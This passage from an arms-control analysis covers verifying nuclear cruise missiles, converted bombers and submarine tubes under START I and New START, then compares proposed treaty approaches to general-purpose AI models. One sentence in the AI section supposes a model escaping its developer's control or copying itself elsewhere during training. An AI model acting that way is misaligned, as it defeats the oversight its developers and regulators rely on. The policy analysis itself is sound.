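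The Soviet Navy had used Sovietnik before. Belyaev and colleagues report that in 1978 and 1979 it detected nuclear weapons on American ships in the Mediterranean, including the aircraft carrier America. On a later visit to the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, which developed the system, Cochran heard that it could count unshielded warheads on deck to within one, and could detect but not count bombs below a carrier's deck. If these accounts are right, the US Navy's policy of silence kept the secret better from foreign port authorities than from the Soviet Union.

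Two other Soviet instruments failed to detect the warhead. One, on a vessel that steamed alongside the Slava, registered only the radioactivity of the ship's steel. The other, a gamma-ray telescope on shore, was too far away.

### What the experiment proved

Before the experiment, a Soviet academician claimed that detectors could find warheads from kilometres away. A joint group of American and Soviet scientists calculated a range of tens of metres at most, and the Slava results supported the scientists' estimate. When the teams met in Washington in December 1989, they agreed that a portable gamma-ray detector or a detector on a helicopter could locate a nuclear SS-N-12 in its normal position. They also agreed that it would be extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to detect a warhead that was shielded, stored near a ship's nuclear reactor, or made without plutonium-240 or uranium-232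 (a by-product of nuclear reactors that emits very penetrating gamma rays).

The warhead on the Slava was easy to detect. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Fetter, von Hippel and colleagues, 1990) acknowledges that the launcher was unshielded and exposed above the deck. The launch tube had room for a thick layer of tungsten, which would have hidden the warhead. Inspectors could have discovered the tungsten by looking inside the tube, or by placing a gamma-ray source on one side and measuring how much radiation came through.

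The Office of Technology Assessment was unimpressed by the experiment because researchers had little doubt beforehand that a good detector could find an unshielded warhead. It wrote that the experiment did not address the hard questions, which were whether a cheater could build a warhead that gave off less radiation, whether a crew could hide warheads below deck and fit them after the inspectors left, and whether either navy would put up with a thorough search. On hiding warheads, Fetter and colleagues wrote that technicians could not credibly refit American missiles at sea without making them unreliable. It also did not look possible to lift a missile out of the Slava's tubes at sea without a crane from another ship.

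A second dispute was about whether the measurements could reveal secrets of the warhead's design. Fetter and colleagues tried to reconstruct the warhead from the gamma rays and found that many different designs fitted the data, with plutonium masses anywhere from 3 to 6 kilograms. They concluded that a measurement of less than an hour from a few positions could not reveal sensitive design details. The Russian weapons laboratories disagreed. American scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory instead searched a library of American designs for the one that best fitted the Soviet data. Cochran heard that they had identified the general type of weapon, which he did not think harmed Soviet security.

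The laboratories' concern was reasonable, because an analyst who knows how warheads are built can learn more from the same data than other analysts can. To limit what the data revealed, Fetter and colleagues proposed a detector that would record only a few narrow bands of energy, enough to identify uranium and plutonium but little else. Each side would then have had to make sure that the other's detector did not secretly record more.

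### Factory gates, tags and a total ban

Specialists also proposed ways of following missiles from the factory, so that inspectors would not have to search for warheads on ships.

One idea was to station monitors at the factory gate, as at Votkinsk, where American inspectors X-rayed missile canisters to tell the SS-20 from the SS-25 by small differences in length and diameter. The X-ray machine protected Soviet secrets by not imaging the central part of the missile. Monitors could have watched declared SLCM plants too, but they would have seen only airframes, and nothing on the outside showed whether an airframe was for a nuclear or a conventional missile. They would also have missed any missiles made at an undeclared plant.

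Tags and seals would have let inspectors identify each legal missile. A tag is a mark that nobody can copy. The best-developed type was a paint containing reflective particles, whose random pattern inspectors could photograph and compare later. A seal, such as a net of optical fibres around the canister, would have shown whether anyone had opened it. Both sides would have brought their existing SLCMs to a special site on shore, where inspectors would have checked that they were conventional, then tagged and sealed them. Any missile later found without a tag would have been illegal, whatever it carried.

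Tagging would have spared inspectors from retesting every missile. It would not have helped with a missile that never came to the site, unless inspectors could look for untagged missiles on ships. If they read the tags only at loading docks, a cheater could load illegal missiles elsewhere. Seals for cruise missile canisters were still at an early stage of development, and the START negotiators had considered and rejected tags and seals even for mobile ballistic missiles.

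Another option was to make the variants look different, as START I required for newer air-launched missiles. Inspectors can easily check an external difference once a missile is out of its canister, but SLCMs are kept in canisters or launch tubes, which inspectors would have had to open. An external difference also proves little by itself, because a cheater could make a nuclear missile look like a conventional one. Inspectors would still have needed a detector to confirm at least once that a missile with the conventional features carried a conventional warhead.

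The most thorough proposal was to ban nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles altogether. Inspectors would not have to count them, because even one would be a violation. They could also use more revealing instruments, because these missiles would carry no legal warheads whose design an inspector might learn.

A ban could still fail if a government hid missiles before it took effect, built them in secret, or used parts from nuclear ALCMs, which START I still allowed countries to produce. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that no monitoring system would detect secret stockpiles or small secret deployments. Monitoring could only force a cheater to work in hidden facilities, which would raise the cost and the risk of exposure. Exposure could also be accidental. In 1990, according to press reports the office cites, particles on the clothes of hostages freed from Iraq suggested that their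 captors had held them near a uranium enrichment plant.

### What treaty inspectors did with detectors

The treaties did use radiation detectors, but for narrower tasks. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors measured the neutrons from an SS-20, which had three warheads, and from an SS-25, which had one. They later compared readings at former SS-20 bases with these benchmarks to confirm that the missiles there were SS-25s.

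START I used detectors to confirm that a conventional ALCM was conventional. Its inspection annexes, *Procedures for the Inspection of Covered Objects, Containers, Launch Canisters, Vehicles* and related texts, set out two procedures. The first applied when a country presented a new conventional type to the other side. The inspectors:

- measured the container, and waited while the hosts took the missile out of their sight in a way that assured them it was the same missile;
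- used a detector to confirm that the missile was non-nuclear;
- measured the features that distinguished it from nuclear missiles;
- could also use the detector and a radioactive source to check that the container did not block radiation.

The second procedure applied at bomber bases where the treaty forbade long-range nuclear ALCMs. On each visit, inspectors could choose up to three missiles or large containers in the weapon stores. They held the detector against the outside of a container, and if it registered radiation, the hosts had to open it. If the inspectors looked inside and still could not rule out a nuclear ALCM, the hosts took the contents out to be viewed and measured. If doubt remained, the inspectors recorded it in their report, with photographs if they requested them.

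New START kept the detectors, mainly for checking decoys and ballast. Its *Annex on Inspection Activities* specified two neutron counters for each team and a weak neutron source to calibrate them. The host could examine all the equipment and impound anything that might have another use. The American counters came from Sandia National Laboratories, a nuclear weapons laboratory. By February 2018, inspectors had recently used Sandia's newer model in Russia for the first time (*New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections*).

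These instruments counted neutrons but did not measure gamma-ray energies, so they were less informative than the germanium crystal on the Slava. They were probably also easier for weapons laboratories to accept, since a neutron count reveals little about how a warhead is built. But a warhead made with uranium and no plutonium emits very few neutrons, so a low count alone did not prove that an object was non-nuclear. START I's provisions for opening containers and measuring missiles reduced this weakness.

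Confirming that a declared object is conventional is much easier than finding a hidden warhead. The inspectors know where the object is and can put the detector next to it. The owner wants them to succeed, because otherwise the object may count as nuclear, so it has reason to remove anything that interferes with the measurement. If the reading is ambiguous, the owner has to explain it. When inspectors search a ship for a hidden warhead, they don't know where to put the detector, the owner wants them to fail, and a low reading may mean either that there is no warhead or that it is well shielded.

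### Physics or access

The American claim that SLCM limits were unverifiable was much weaker for missiles on ships than for missiles in general. The Slava experiment showed that an inspector standing next to a launch tube can usually tell whether an unshielded missile in it is nuclear. Checks for shielding would have been awkward but feasible. *Dispelling Myths about Verification of Sea-Launched Cruise Missiles* (Lewis, Ride and Townsend, 1989) disputed the general belief that limits were nearly impossible to verify. The Office of Technology Assessment was more sceptical, but still thought that the United States could monitor the SLCMs deployed on ships from day to day, though this might require inspections on board.

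The Navy would not allow such inspections, and the government showed little interest in finding out whether they would work and opposed the Black Sea experiment. Afterward, Cochran wrote to General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to suggest that both sides store their ships' tactical nuclear weapons ashore. Powell replied in December 1989 that storage ashore did not suit the Navy's operating procedures and that reloading the weapons in a crisis might send an exaggerated signal. Only his third objection was about verification. Less than two years later, Bush ordered the weapons ashore anyway.

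The Navy had reason to be reluctant. Inspections would have been reciprocal, and secrets about quiet submarines were probably worth more to the United States than an exact count of Soviet SLCMs. But the risk of exposing those secrets doesn't show that limits are inherently unverifiable.

The claim is stronger for missiles kept on land. Opening every ship to inspection would not have shown how many nuclear SLCMs either side had in storage, and detectors with a range of a few metres cannot be used to search a country. The Office of Technology Assessment doubted that even a right to inspect any site at short notice would catch much, because hours would pass before inspectors arrived. A treaty limiting all nuclear SLCMs would therefore have left real uncertainty even if the Navy had cooperated fully. The 1991 declarations, however, set a ceiling only on missiles aboard ships and submarines, which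 inspectors could have checked.

The evidence has not changed much since. In 2011 Cochran described the Slava data as the only unclassified gamma-ray spectrum of a nuclear warhead. The CNDSI Oral History Project's *Interview with Steve Fetter* (2026) covers the experiment, and Meduza's *The U.S. says Russia is building a nuclear weapon for space* (2026) recounts it while asking how anyone could prove that a satellite 1,200 miles up contains a warhead. That is about 25,000 times the farthest distance at which the helicopters detected the Slava's warhead, so the same signal would be about 600 million times weaker on the ground. An inspecting spacecraft would have to fly almost alongside the satellite. Meduza also concludes from the experiment that the future START treaty could be verified, but this overstates the result, because START I left out the kind of missile that the scientists had measured.

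A harder version of the same experiment would answer the question for ships. One navy would load a destroyer and a submarine with a mixture of nuclear and conventional missiles and try to hide the nuclear ones, with shielding if it chose. Inspectors who did not know which missiles were nuclear would have a fixed time aboard and an instrument both sides had approved. Repeated trials would show how often they missed a warhead and how often they raised a false alarm, and weapons designers could check whether the recorded data revealed secrets. Missiles on land would need a different method, such as a declared list of every warhead and a right to check it inside the storage bunkers that Russia kept closed to New START inspectors. Neither the United States nor Russia now has the right to take even a neutron counter to the other's bases.

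## How easily can a conventional system be made nuclear again?

An inspection of a conventional bomber proves more if the owner would need a long time to put the nuclear equipment back, and if others would notice. START I simply forbade the owner to put it back, whereas New START required the owner to make the bomber incapable of nuclear use in a way the other side could confirm.

### The test and the procedure

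Under New START, a country could remove a launcher or heavy bomber from the treaty's limits by eliminating or converting it. Elimination meant wrecking it. To eliminate a bomber, workers cut off a wing or the tail, or cut the fuselage in two, at a place that was obviously not an assembly joint, then left the pieces in the open for 60 days so that satellites could see them. Conversion left the bomber or submarine in service.

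The Obama administration's commentary on the treaty, *New START ABA*, sets out the steps of a conversion:

- The owner notified the other side that it had started work, and said which procedure it was using.
- The first time it converted a launcher or bomber of a given type, it held an exhibition to demonstrate the procedure and show the features by which inspectors could recognise later conversions.
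- It notified the other side when each conversion was complete.
- For the next 30 days it kept the converted item available for inspection. A bomber had to stay on the ground at a viewing site, and a submarine had to be available at its base.

The protocol let a navy make a launch tube too short or too narrow for its smallest SLBM, or remove parts of the launch system. It let an air force modify the places where missile racks attach to a bomber. Either could also invent its own procedure, which it had to describe to the other side about five days after starting work. It then had to answer questions in the treaty's commission, but it did not have to stop work if the other side objected.

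START I had been stricter. According to *START I -- Article by Article Legal Analysis*, the owner had to follow the protocol's procedures, and a converted item stayed under the limits on converted items, such as the cap on conventional bombers. The Congressional Research Service describes New START's monitoring as less costly and less complex. Russia had complained about the cost of conversion and elimination under START I and had wanted some of this flexibility.

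The treaty did not specify how long "incapable" had to last, or how expensive it had to be to undo. The commentary comes closest to doing so in a passage on accidents. A bomber damaged beyond repair left the count, and "beyond repair" included cases where repair would be impractically expensive. This standard did not apply to bombers converted deliberately.

### What the Air Force and the Navy changed

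The B-1B was the simplest case because the US Air Force converted all of them. Inspectors did not have to tell nuclear B-1Bs from conventional ones, and a single aircraft with nuclear fittings would have been evidence of cheating. Between 2007 and 2011, technicians welded a metal sleeve into the external fittings that would have held racks for nuclear cruise missiles. They also removed the cable connectors in the weapons bays that would have carried the arming signal to a nuclear weapon.

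The Air Force converted only part of its B-52H fleet, starting in the summer of 2015 with an aircraft at Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. The best public description of the work is in a letter that Russia sent to American lawmakers in December 2018, quoted in TWZ's *Russia Says Its Own New Weapons Are Exempt* (2019). Technicians removed an interconnection box and the switch that enables the weapons' codes, fitted a plate to block the switch, took out cable connectors and capped the loose bundles of wire. The wiring apparently stayed in the aircraft.

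All these changes are internal, so the Air Force also wanted a difference visible from outside. Shortly before the work began, Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, the head of Air Force Global Strike Command, said there would be a box on the outside showing "which ones are modified" (Air & Space Forces Magazine). In practice, the nuclear aircraft carry the visible mark. Army Recognition's *Nuclear-capable B-52H Stratofortress bomber flies near Venezuela* describes small triangular fairings on each side of the rear fuselage, known as "New START fins", which an observer on social media used in 2025 to identify a nuclear-capable bomber in a photograph. Scappatura and Tanter's *Nuclear-Capable B-52H Stratofortress Bombers* (2024) shows how people in host countries can tell the two kinds apart from public information.

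The fins therefore make a B-52H very easy to classify, but they work like a label. Adding or removing a fairing does not change the switches and wires inside, so the absence of fins shows only what the Air Force has declared the aircraft to be.

Published figures for the number of converted B-52Hs differ slightly. Air Force Global Strike Command's *AFGSC completes first New START bomber conversion* gives a plan to convert 42 aircraft, 30 in service and 12 in storage in Arizona. Russia later objected to the conversion of 41, which *After New START* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2026) divides into 30 in the active fleet, 10 in storage and one lost in an accident. The difference is probably one aircraft that the Air Force took out of storage in 2015 to replace a bomber damaged by fire, which would have left 11 to convert in storage. It later took another from storage to replace the one that crashed,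 which would explain why 30 are in service and 10 in storage.

The Navy made the most drastic conversion. In the 2000s it rebuilt four of its 18 Ohio-class submarines to carry up to 154 Tomahawks each, in tubes that had held Trident missiles. It permanently turned the two forward tubes on each into chambers for special forces to leave and re-enter the submarine underwater, according to a Navy description quoted by 19FortyFive, a defence website. The tubes on these submarines still counted under START I because the Navy had not cut them out, but New START let the United States remove them from the count.

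The other 14 boats kept their nuclear role, but the Navy disabled four of the 24 launch tubes on each. A gas generator, a small charge of solid fuel, produces the pressure that pushes a Trident missile out of its tube and up to the surface before the missile's motor fires. Technicians removed the gas generators from the four tubes and bolted the covers shut. Kristensen (2017), in *New START Data Shows US Implementation, Questions About Bomber Force*, found from treaty data that the Navy appeared to have done this on nine of the 14 boats by March 2017, leaving 20 tubes on the other five.

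### The dispute over 101 launchers

Kristensen's figures also show that the United States planned to have 454 ICBM launchers, 280 submarine tubes and 66 nuclear bombers, which adds up to exactly the limit of 800. Any conversion that did not count would therefore put it over the limit.

On 5 February 2018, the day the limits took effect, Russia announced that it had met them but could not confirm that the United States had made 56 Trident tubes and 41 B-52Hs incapable of nuclear use. It also objected that the United States had stopped counting four "silo training launchers" after renaming them "training silos", a category that the treaty did not contain. The Day's *Russia accuses U.S. of violating nuclear pact ahead of summit* reports that by 2021 the Russian foreign ministry was saying that the United States was 101 over the limit, which would have made the real total 901.

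The United States said it was in full compliance. It argued mainly that the treaty required a converted launcher to be incapable of firing a missile but did not require the change to be irreversible. It also pointed out that Russia could use its regular inspections to check that the changes were still in place.

Russia's inspectors had examined a converted B-52H and the tubes on one submarine, the USS West Virginia. They could look at the equipment but, as Scappatura and Tanter understand Russia's complaint, had no right to test whether the electronics in the weapons bay worked. Russia also doubted it could verify that the other 40 bombers had been converted the same way.

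Washington offered to declare in writing, at cabinet level, that it did not intend to return the B-52Hs to their earlier configuration. It also offered a closer look at the steel plate sealing the submarine tubes. In its letter, Russia called these offers "a step in the right direction" and asked for additional measures. According to the independent analyst Pavel Podvig, the two governments also considered a joint statement recording their disagreement, but did not issue one.

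Podvig looked into the technical details in April 2018 and at first thought that Russia probably had a point, because the tube conversion was reversible and the United States did not seem to dispute this. Putting back a gas generator and unbolting a cover might not be trivial, but the tube could still hold a missile, so he thought it more appropriate to count it as an empty launcher. He suggested that the Navy pour concrete into the tubes, or do something similar, to remove them from the count. He then learned that the protocol listed the removal of launch equipment as an acceptable method, and concluded that Russia's case was weaker than he had thought, though it still had some merit.

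He was less worried about the bombers. He thought any bomber conversion could be reversed too, because much of the difference between a nuclear and a conventional bomber is a socket that connects a nuclear weapon's arming mechanism to the aircraft. But governments understand that risk and have other ways of judging whether a bomber has a nuclear mission.

Podvig mostly agreed with Washington about the training silos. The treaty counted only "full-scale" training launchers, and the silos were replicas that could not launch anything. Since the United States had reported the same silos under START I, he thought it should show Russia why they no longer counted. This would have been easy, as one of the bases had once offered public tours of its training silo.

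The United States had the better argument on the text of the treaty. The commentary distinguishes an eliminated weapon, which can never serve as a strategic weapon again, from a converted one, which the owner may keep using for other purposes. This distinction makes little sense if conversion also has to be permanent. Alexander Golts, a defence expert in Moscow, called the accusations "fairly strange" because the treaty allowed what the United States had done.

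Russia had the better argument about the engineering. Its inspectors could confirm that a tube had no gas generator on the day they visited, and the United States answered concerns about later changes by saying that they could come back. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid-19 and had not resumed when Russia suspended the treaty. The American argument relied on these inspections, although Russia was largely responsible for their loss.

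The treaty also treated similar launchers differently. The Air Force kept 50 ICBM silos empty but "warm", as Kristensen puts it, and ready to take missiles again. Those silos counted toward the limit of 800 and submarine tubes without gas generators did not, even though the two differed only in how much work it would take to load them.

### What happened when the limits lapsed

Congress began preparing for the end of New START well before it expired. In the summer of 2024 the armed services committees of both houses proposed making the conventional B-52Hs nuclear again. The Air Force estimated that the work would cost $4.5 million, and Brian Knight, an official in the B-52 programme office, called it "relatively easy" (Albon 2024, *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*).

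The $4.5 million covers the roughly 30 converted bombers in service, at about $150,000 each. It does not cover the ten in storage, which would first need work to fly again, and it is far too small to include cruise missiles or warheads. The Air Force expected to do the conversions back to nuclear use during maintenance already scheduled, which keeps the figure low. Brigadier General Erik Quigley, who oversaw the bomber programmes, said the workload was manageable but would mean adjusting a maintenance schedule that the service usually sets two years in advance.

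Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, thought the cost would be much higher and the work would interrupt upgrades meant to keep the B-52 flying into the 2050s. He and other opponents also worried that planning for reconversion would complicate future negotiations. Mark Gunzinger, a former B-52 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, a think tank linked to the main association of Air Force supporters, replied that the wiring was probably still in place and the missing parts could be reinstalled. He has described the partial conversion as "a hedge against future uncertainty".

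President Biden signed the resulting law on 23 December 2024. Under Section 1626, reconversion is to begin within 30 days of the end of New START and finish by 31 December 2029. Scappatura and Tanter explain that reconversion isn't automatic, because the law gives the Secretary of the Air Force discretion to do the work if the administration wants it. The law does not specify whether reconversion includes the aircraft in storage.

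After the treaty expired in February 2026, Air Force Global Strike Command told TWZ that it could make the entire B-52 fleet nuclear-capable "if directed by the President", and put several warheads on each Minuteman III again (TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable*). The command's head, General Thomas Bussiere, had said much the same the previous June, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Ready to Deploy More Nukes Once Arms Control Treaty Ends* (2025). By late 2026 there was no public sign that the Air Force had reconverted any B-52H, although it told TWZ that it would not comment on its force posture.

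The Department of War's *FY2026 Mandatory Funding Allocation Plan* gives the Navy $62 million to convert its Ohio-class tubes back, on top of $60 million in the regular budget, but bars it from committing the $62 million before March 2026. The money would pay for repairing and replacing tube components, and for engineers to develop and test a procedure for undoing the conversion. Some of it would go to other things, including railcars to move missiles between the Navy's two Trident bases and help for suppliers of ageing parts. According to the plan, the purpose was to put more missiles on alert quickly if New START expired.

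The tubes seem to have stayed shut so far. In October 2026, Lieutenant Commander Andrea Howard of the US Navy still put the number of operational tubes at 20 per boat (Howard 2026, *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries*).

### Cost, time and visibility

The table compares what it would take to reverse each of the four conversions.

| System | Cost of reversal | Time | What outsiders could see |
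|---|---|---|---|
| B-52H (30 in service) | $4.5 million, about $150,000 each | By the end of 2029 on the law's timetable, probably much sooner in an emergency | Fins, if the Air Force fitted them; the rest is inside |
| Trident tubes (56) | Up to $122 million, which also pays for other work | Unknown; the Navy still had to develop the procedure in 2026 | Little by satellite; inspectors could see whether a tube was sealed |
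| B-1B | No public estimate | No public estimate | Welded sleeves, at close range |
| Ohio cruise missile submarines (4) | No public estimate | A long shipyard rebuild | A submarine in a shipyard for many months |

The B-52H conversion is the cheapest to reverse and the hardest to monitor, and the United States could most easily surprise Russia by reversing it. If all of the $122 million went to the submarine launch tubes, converting each one back would cost about $2.2 million, nearly 15 times as much as converting a bomber back. The Navy also needed time to work out how to reverse its own conversion, which suggests that the tubes could not return to service overnight, as Russia may have feared. The four cruise missile submarines would be the hardest to convert back, but this will soon stop mattering, since *The US Navy's plan for almost 20 guided missile subs* reports that they began to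 retire in 2026.

A reopened tube or a rewired bomber also needs a weapon. Scappatura and Tanter calculate that the 46 B-52Hs that stayed nuclear could carry 920 cruise missiles, and that 30 more bombers would raise this to 1,520. But they put the number of nuclear cruise missiles assigned to the B-52 at about 500, and the B-52 is no longer authorised to carry any other nuclear weapon. The current nuclear bombers have room for nearly twice as many missiles as are assigned to them. Converting 30 more back would let the Air Force spread the same missiles over more aircraft and bases, but would not add warheads unless the Air Force also had more missiles.

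The submarines face a similar shortage. Vice Admiral Johnny Wolfe, who runs the Navy's strategic weapons programmes, told Congress in April 2026 that building more of the current Trident missiles was not practical, because some parts are obsolete and the industrial base is weak (Wolfe (2026), in *FY 2027 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*). The replacement missile is due in 2039. Any missiles for the reopened tubes would have to come from the existing stock, which must also supply the first eight of the new Columbia-class submarines.

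Loading more warheads onto the missiles already aboard submarines would also be quicker than reopening converted tubes. At START I's figure of eight warheads per missile, putting four more missiles on each of the 12 submarines that the Navy planned to keep loaded would add 384 warheads. Filling the 240 missiles already aboard to eight each would add 830 to the planned 1,090. Podvig said in 2018 that the United States could add many warheads with or without the converted tubes.

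### Irreversibility or warning

A rule requiring irreversible conversion would have been reasonable for the Trident tubes. The Navy had no other use for them, so making them too narrow for a missile, already one of the listed methods, would have removed no conventional capability. The Navy would have lost only the option of reopening them, which Russia wanted it to give up. That loss would have been modest, since the Ohio class is near the end of its life and each Columbia-class submarine will have only 16 tubes.

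Bombers are different because they need nearly everything for conventional missions that they need for nuclear ones. The Air Force could not permanently remove the B-52H's ability to carry nuclear weapons without also damaging its ability to carry conventional ones, or at least not without a rebuild that cost more than the exemption was worth. The B-1B is an intermediate case. Its welded sleeve is harder to undo than a missing switch, inspectors can check it by looking, and it stays in place when inspections stop.

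For bombers, then, a treaty should provide early warning of reconversion. It could set a minimum time for the work, require the owner to do it at declared sites, and require notice before it starts, as START II would have done with its 90 days. The warning needs to be long enough for the other side to respond, for instance by adding warheads to its own missiles. If reconversion takes only a few days in an ordinary hangar, a notice period will not help against a government that is willing to cheat, and the main protection is a cap on the number of exempt bombers. New START had neither a notice period nor a cap.

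Russia got long warning of the American plans. The committees published their proposals, the Air Force gave reporters an estimate, and the law came into force more than 13 months before the treaty ended. But Russia got this warning because Congress works largely in public, and the United States could not count on the same from Moscow. A treaty has to provide warning even when the owner's legislature debates nothing in public. For a bomber like the B-52H, inspectors would need the right to open the panels and test the circuits on aircraft they choose, and that right would have to survive political quarrels like the ones that ended inspections under New START.

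## Three positions on general-purpose AI models

No treaty limits AI models, but researchers have drafted several, and companies, officials and critics have said what one should or should not cover. Their views roughly match the three approaches in the strategic arms treaties. Some would count every model whose training used more than a set amount of computing, much as START I counted every ICBM. Others would test models for dangerous abilities and exempt those that lack them, which resembles the exemption for conventional bombers. A third group would not limit the models themselves, but would make rules, or only promises, about how governments and companies use them.

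### Counting every model above a line

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards it, possibly for decades. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) published a conference version under the same title that July, and still wrote that the political will for such an agreement did not exist.

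The draft measures a model by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. It also limits the computing power that anyone may keep outside monitored facilities to the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips. Together, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. The last column of the table shows how long they would need, running continuously, to reach each of the draft's thresholds.

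| Training compute | Rule above this level | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² operations | Training needs approval and monitoring | About a week |
| 10²³ operations | No further training of models that predate the agreement | About ten weeks |
| 10²⁴ operations | No training of new models | About two years |

The thresholds are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. People could keep using those models. A treaty could not recall the many models whose developers have released the weights (the trained parameters, which let anyone run and alter a model), but it could forbid large amounts of further training.

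A developer who wanted to train a model using between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would first have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computation required. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the training in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list, and the coalition's technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause.

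Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they take much of this from arms control. Governments would give the technical body a register of their large chip clusters, with serial numbers where possible, update it at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Scher and colleagues cite START I's exchange of data on weapon locations as a precedent for the register, and its ban on basing ICBMs at space-launch sites as a precedent for keeping AI chips apart from other computers. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) also cites the monitors at missile factories under the INF Treaty as a model for monitoring chip plants. Scher and colleagues warn that precedents show only that governments can agree to such measures, not that they would work for AI.

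As precedents for the numerical caps, they cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, START I's limits, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the great naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. A closer parallel is START I's rule that one flight test for weapon delivery made every missile of that type count as a weapon. Under the draft, anyone who trains a model beyond the limits without permission "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Under both rules, inspectors do not have to find out what the owner intends.

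Scher and colleagues argue for counting everything because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, although they "would prefer to limit training based on the capabilities of the trained system". They think it is dangerous to wait and find out, because governments would then have to control every use of a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, and that is more invasive than controlling training. They also think an agreement on superintelligence would fail completely if one country built it, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons.

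They also admit that the agreement would give up useful AI, surrender the American lead, expose some secrets to inspectors and hurt industry and financial markets. Because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computing power, it would also ban some AI research, whereas START I and New START did not restrict research on missiles. The draft allows exemptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, which could exceed even the 10²⁴ limit under supervision. These examples are specialised systems, and the draft has no exemption for a general-purpose model whose developer has merely restricted it to harmless uses.

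The argument is strong if the next generation of models could kill everyone and tests would not give enough warning. For anyone who thinks the danger is smaller or slower, following it would mean giving up far more than counting conventional ICBMs did, since neither government had any in service.

Other proposals and laws draw a similar line with milder consequences. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would ban developing AI systems that use more than an agreed amount of computing and start negotiations on an agency to enforce the ban. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times MIRI's limit. About 30 models had passed that level by 2025, according to MIRI. Developers of such models must notify the European Commission, test the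 models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

Like the arms treaties, the AI Act has a counting rule, but it sets no limit, so a company may train as many models above the threshold as it likes if it meets the obligations for each. The Act also leaves out AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. START I did the opposite, covering weapons and mostly ignoring rockets for civilian use.

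In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) make a case for cooperation that relies less on the danger of today's models. People who want the United States to race to superintelligence assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman reply that, if so, a rival would have good reason to attack or sabotage the leading project before it succeeded. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back than race if it is confident that the other is doing the same. That confidence depends on being able to tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI work, which they argue is possible.

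If they are right, a treaty could set its limit well above ordinary models and leave most of the industry unaffected. MIRI's draft instead sets its limit below models that companies already sell, because Scher and colleagues do not think anyone knows where the dangerous level begins. In a talk on the proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, Scher acknowledged that distinguishing benign from dangerous AI activities would be difficult.

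### Exempting models that lack a dangerous ability

Under a rule based on ability, a treaty would restrict a model only if it could do something dangerous, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks without human help. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese company Zhipu AI, adopted a version of this rule for themselves in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it could not keep below them.

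The proposal in *new ai safety treaty paper out*, a forum post summarising a review of recent treaty ideas, would give governments a similar power. Any model above a compute threshold would need audits of the model itself, the developer's information security and how the developer is run. A network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

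The AI Act contains a narrower exemption of the same kind. The developer of a model that passes 10²⁵ operations may argue that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The developer has to supply the evidence, and the Commission can reject the argument. START I similarly put the burden of proof on the bomber's owner, by counting a bomber as a carrier of nuclear cruise missiles if inspectors could not recognise it.

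The main advantage of such a rule is that it regulates models by the harm they could do. A weather-forecasting model trained with enormous amounts of computing would not need a licence, while a small model that turned out to be good at designing pathogens would. The rule would also reward developers for removing dangerous abilities or never adding them, as START I rewarded air forces for making conventional bombers easy to recognise. A pure compute limit offers developers no such reward for making a large model safer.

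Part of the difficulty is timing. Auditors can test for an ability only once a model has it, and Scher and colleagues want to stop training before that point. A missile inspector, by contrast, can safely wait until the missile is in its silo. Testing a finished model before release is soon enough if the main danger is that people will misuse it, but too late if the model could escape its developer's control or copy itself elsewhere during training.

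Developers have meanwhile begun to offer the same model to different users on different terms. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025), which reports the company's safety testing, describes a programme that lets vetted life-science institutions apply for a less restricted version. Other users get a version with safeguards against requests that could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI treats this as part of its own safety policy, not as arms control.

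Anthropic went further in April 2026. According to *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), the company disclosed that a model called Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser, including one 27 years old. Anthropic responded by giving a selected group of defenders privileged access. Dodge and Hochberg object that this delayed the spread of the offensive capability without containing it.

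These arrangements are weaker grounds for an exemption than a complete lack of the ability. The public and vetted versions may share most or all of their trained parameters, and differ in filters, instructions or the list of people allowed to use them. A treaty that exempted the public version would do so because of its safeguards, much as New START exempted a B-52H because of a missing switch and some disconnected wiring. The treaty's value would depend on whether outsiders could check those safeguards and how quickly the developer could remove them.

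### Restricting conduct and leaving the models alone

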